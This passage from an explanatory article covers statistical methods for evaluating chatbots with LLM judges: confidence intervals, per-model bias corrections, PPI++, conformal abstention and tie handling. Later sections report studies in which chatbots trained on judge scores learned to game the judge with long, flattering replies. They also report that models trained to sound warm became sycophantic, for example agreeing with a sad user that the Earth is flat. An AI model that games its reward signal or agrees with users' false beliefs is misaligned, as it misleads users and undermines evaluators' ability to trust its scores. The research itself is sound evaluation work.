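If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, each average error has a standard error of 0.9/√100 = 0.09. The standard error of the gap is √(0.09² + 0.09²), or about 0.13, so the lead of 0.25 is about two standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about 0 to 0.50, which is borderline evidence that B is better. The judge's own averages add only a little more uncertainty if it scores thousands of responses.

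This calculation treats the errors for A and B as independent. But both chatbots respond to the same contexts, and the judge may overrate both responses to some of them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error falls to 0.11 and the lead is 2.3 standard errors. Researchers can use this correlation by calculating the difference between the two errors for each context.

### Why each chatbot needs its own correction

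Subtracting the same estimate of the judge's error from every chatbot's score can't change their order, although measuring the error only once would take less work. In the example, subtracting the average error of 0.225 from both scores would leave A ahead by 0.10.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with the same bias towards every model would still rank them correctly, but that high agreement with people doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that matches people on 90% of yes-or-no labels can still overstate or understate a model's score by up to 10 percentage points, so in the worst case its ranking of two models is reliable only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Errors also differ between models in dialogue evaluation, where the DSTC12 evaluators overrated Mistral.

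*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested corrections on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with known answers. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. A negative number means Qwen is ahead.

| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
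| Separate correction for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

The shared correction made the judge's mistake worse. It uses a formula that divides by the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as

J = share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the formula greatly magnified the mismatch.

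The separate correction restored the right order in biology but overstated Gemma's lead, and its 95% confidence interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points excluded the true value. In maths, where the models were practically tied, the judge alone gave Qwen a statistically significant lead, which the separate correction removed. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when J is low.

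### How many ratings a judge can save

The correction can also make an estimate less precise if the judge's errors vary more than people's ratings do. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, 100 ratings combined with the judge give about the same precision as 100 × (1.0/0.9)² = 123 ratings without it. If the ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.8, ignoring the judge would give a more precise estimate.

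A refinement called PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the judge's scores a weight, which falls to 0 for a useless judge. With the best weight and many unrated responses, the variance formula given by Dorner and colleagues implies that each human rating is worth

1 / (1 − r²)

ratings, where r is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and people's for that chatbot. This is 1.10 for a correlation of 0.3, 1.33 for 0.5 and 1.96 for 0.7. A correlation of 0.5 is respectable for a judge of recent chatbots, but it saves only a quarter of the human ratings.

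In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) found gains of about this size on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, 100 human preferences were as useful as 120 to 125 without it. They warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the rated items aren't a random sample, for example because researchers chose the ones that looked most interesting.

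Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Their proof covers right-or-wrong scores, so it doesn't apply directly to a five-point scale for engagingness.

So for a single comparison, collecting more ratings may be simpler than adding a judge. The prices reported for Soda-Eval in 2024 were one cent per judged response and 30 cents per human rating. At those prices, judging 2,100 responses would have cost $21, while 23 extra human ratings would have cost about $7. Judging has become much cheaper since then, and a judge is still useful during development, when collecting new ratings after every change would take too long.

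Researchers can also collect fewer ratings by using earlier results to choose the next comparisons, for instance by collecting more preferences between closely matched chatbots. Most versions of the correction assume that earlier answers don't affect which comparisons are sampled. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where earlier preferences determine which models people compare next.

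### Letting a judge abstain

Researchers can let an LLM judge decide the clear cases and send the rest to people, instead of correcting an average. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that limits how often the judge is wrong.

The judge compares two responses and gives a probability that A is better. It gives a verdict only if this is far enough from 50%. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, it needs to be more than 70% sure of either response. To set the threshold, researchers run the judge on n pairs that people have already compared, count the wrong verdicts, k, and choose the lowest threshold for which

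(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.1

With 300 pairs, this allows at most 29 wrong verdicts. If new pairs resemble the old ones, the expected share of wrong verdicts is at most 10%.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on PANEL, their set of 1,800 pairs of responses from four small open models. Three members of the research team supplied the human preferences. The table shows results for one judge and for a majority vote of three runs of the same judge with different prompts. The last column gives the share of wrong verdicts divided by the share of pairs that received a verdict.

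| Contexts | Judge | Pairs with a verdict | Wrong verdicts, out of all pairs | Wrong verdicts, out of verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | One run | 82% | 9% | 12% |
| Emotional support | Three votes | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| Social chat over several sessions | One run | 35% | 10% | 30% |
| Social chat over several sessions | Three votes | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Dialogues from a comprehension test | One run | 46% | 9% | 20% |
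| Dialogues from a comprehension test | Three votes | 57% | 8% | 14% |

The 10% limit is a share of all pairs, including those on which the judge abstains and so can't be wrong. In social chat, the single judge abstained on about two thirds of the pairs, and 30% of its verdicts on the rest were wrong.

The limit also doesn't ensure a fair comparison between chatbots. Suppose people prefer A in 52% of pairs and settle every pair on which the judge abstains. If the judge wrongly favours B in 10% of all pairs and makes no other errors, A's measured win rate falls to 42%. Researchers still need to check whether the judge's errors favour one chatbot in each comparison. They can't drop the abstentions, because the remaining pairs would overrepresent clear wins.

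### Judges that rarely call a tie

LLM judges are less likely than people to rate two chatbots as equally good. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) had people and two LLM judges compare 175 pairs of conversations about booking hotels and restaurants and choose which system the user would find more satisfying. People answered "about the same" in 22% of ratings, while Gemma 4 called a tie in 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%.

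The judges agreed with people in 59% of ratings, more often than people agreed with each other (47%). Excluding ties raised these figures to 76% and 65%. So the judges were fairly good at picking the same winner as people, but they also picked winners in comparisons that people rated as ties.

This can create a false lead. Suppose people prefer A in 39% of pairs, prefer B in 39% and call the other 22% ties. If the judge breaks every tie in favour of the longer answer and A's answers are longer, A wins 61% to 39%. Counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0 lets researchers apply the same correction as for ordinary scores. On a rated sample, people's average for A would be 0.50 and the judge's 0.61, so the correction would remove the false lead.

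### Training a chatbot to please the judge

A judge becomes less trustworthy once developers train a chatbot on its scores. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* describes training Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, to predict the next message in DailyDialog conversations. Another copy of the same model acted as the judge, giving each response a reward of up to 2 for matching the meaning of the original human message and including all its information.

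The rewards rose throughout training, to about 1.4 for a version that answered directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first. But when two people compared the models' responses with the original human messages, without knowing which was which, neither version won any comparisons. The untrained model won 36.5%, and a version trained directly on human messages won 47%. The judge-trained models wrote long, overly accommodating replies full of needless affirmations.

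BlenderBot also learned to exploit evaluators in the experiments by Deriu and colleagues, so the problem isn't limited to one judge. A judge stronger than a 3-billion-parameter model might still be harder to exploit.

Selecting a chatbot by its judge scores can cause a milder form of the same problem. If developers try 20 versions and keep the one with the highest score, they will tend to keep one that the judge overrates. For the final comparison, people should therefore rate new responses from the chosen version, because ratings from before the tuning would understate the judge's error.

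### What a high empathy score can hide

Ratings of empathy or engagingness, however accurate, don't measure whether a chatbot's answers are correct. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on responses rewritten to sound warmer. They then asked the models questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

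On average, the warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap rose to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points, often because the warm versions agreed with the user. In one example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. Under Sharma and colleagues' scheme for coding empathy, the sympathy would still raise the reply's score.

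Retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

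The results don't establish that empathy itself causes errors. The warm rewrites contained validating language as well as empathy, so the models may have learned to agree with users as part of sounding warm. A chatbot could, in principle, acknowledge someone's sadness and still correct them.

Standard tests would not have detected most of the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, which scored 8.6 points lower than its original on the knowledge test.

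Shoaeinaeini and colleagues found a similar trade-off when chatbots adapted to a simulated user's personality. Judges preferred chatbots that adapted to the user's behaviour to ones that didn't, by 60% to 35%, but gave them lower scores for avoiding unsupported claims (4.61 against 4.71 out of 5). Chatbots given the personality in advance scored lower still, at 4.54. The differences in these scores are small, and both the users and the judges were language models.

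Anyone comparing chatbots on empathy can include contexts in which an upset user says something false and count how often each chatbot agrees. If one chatbot agrees 20% of the time and the other 31%, about 240 such contexts would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
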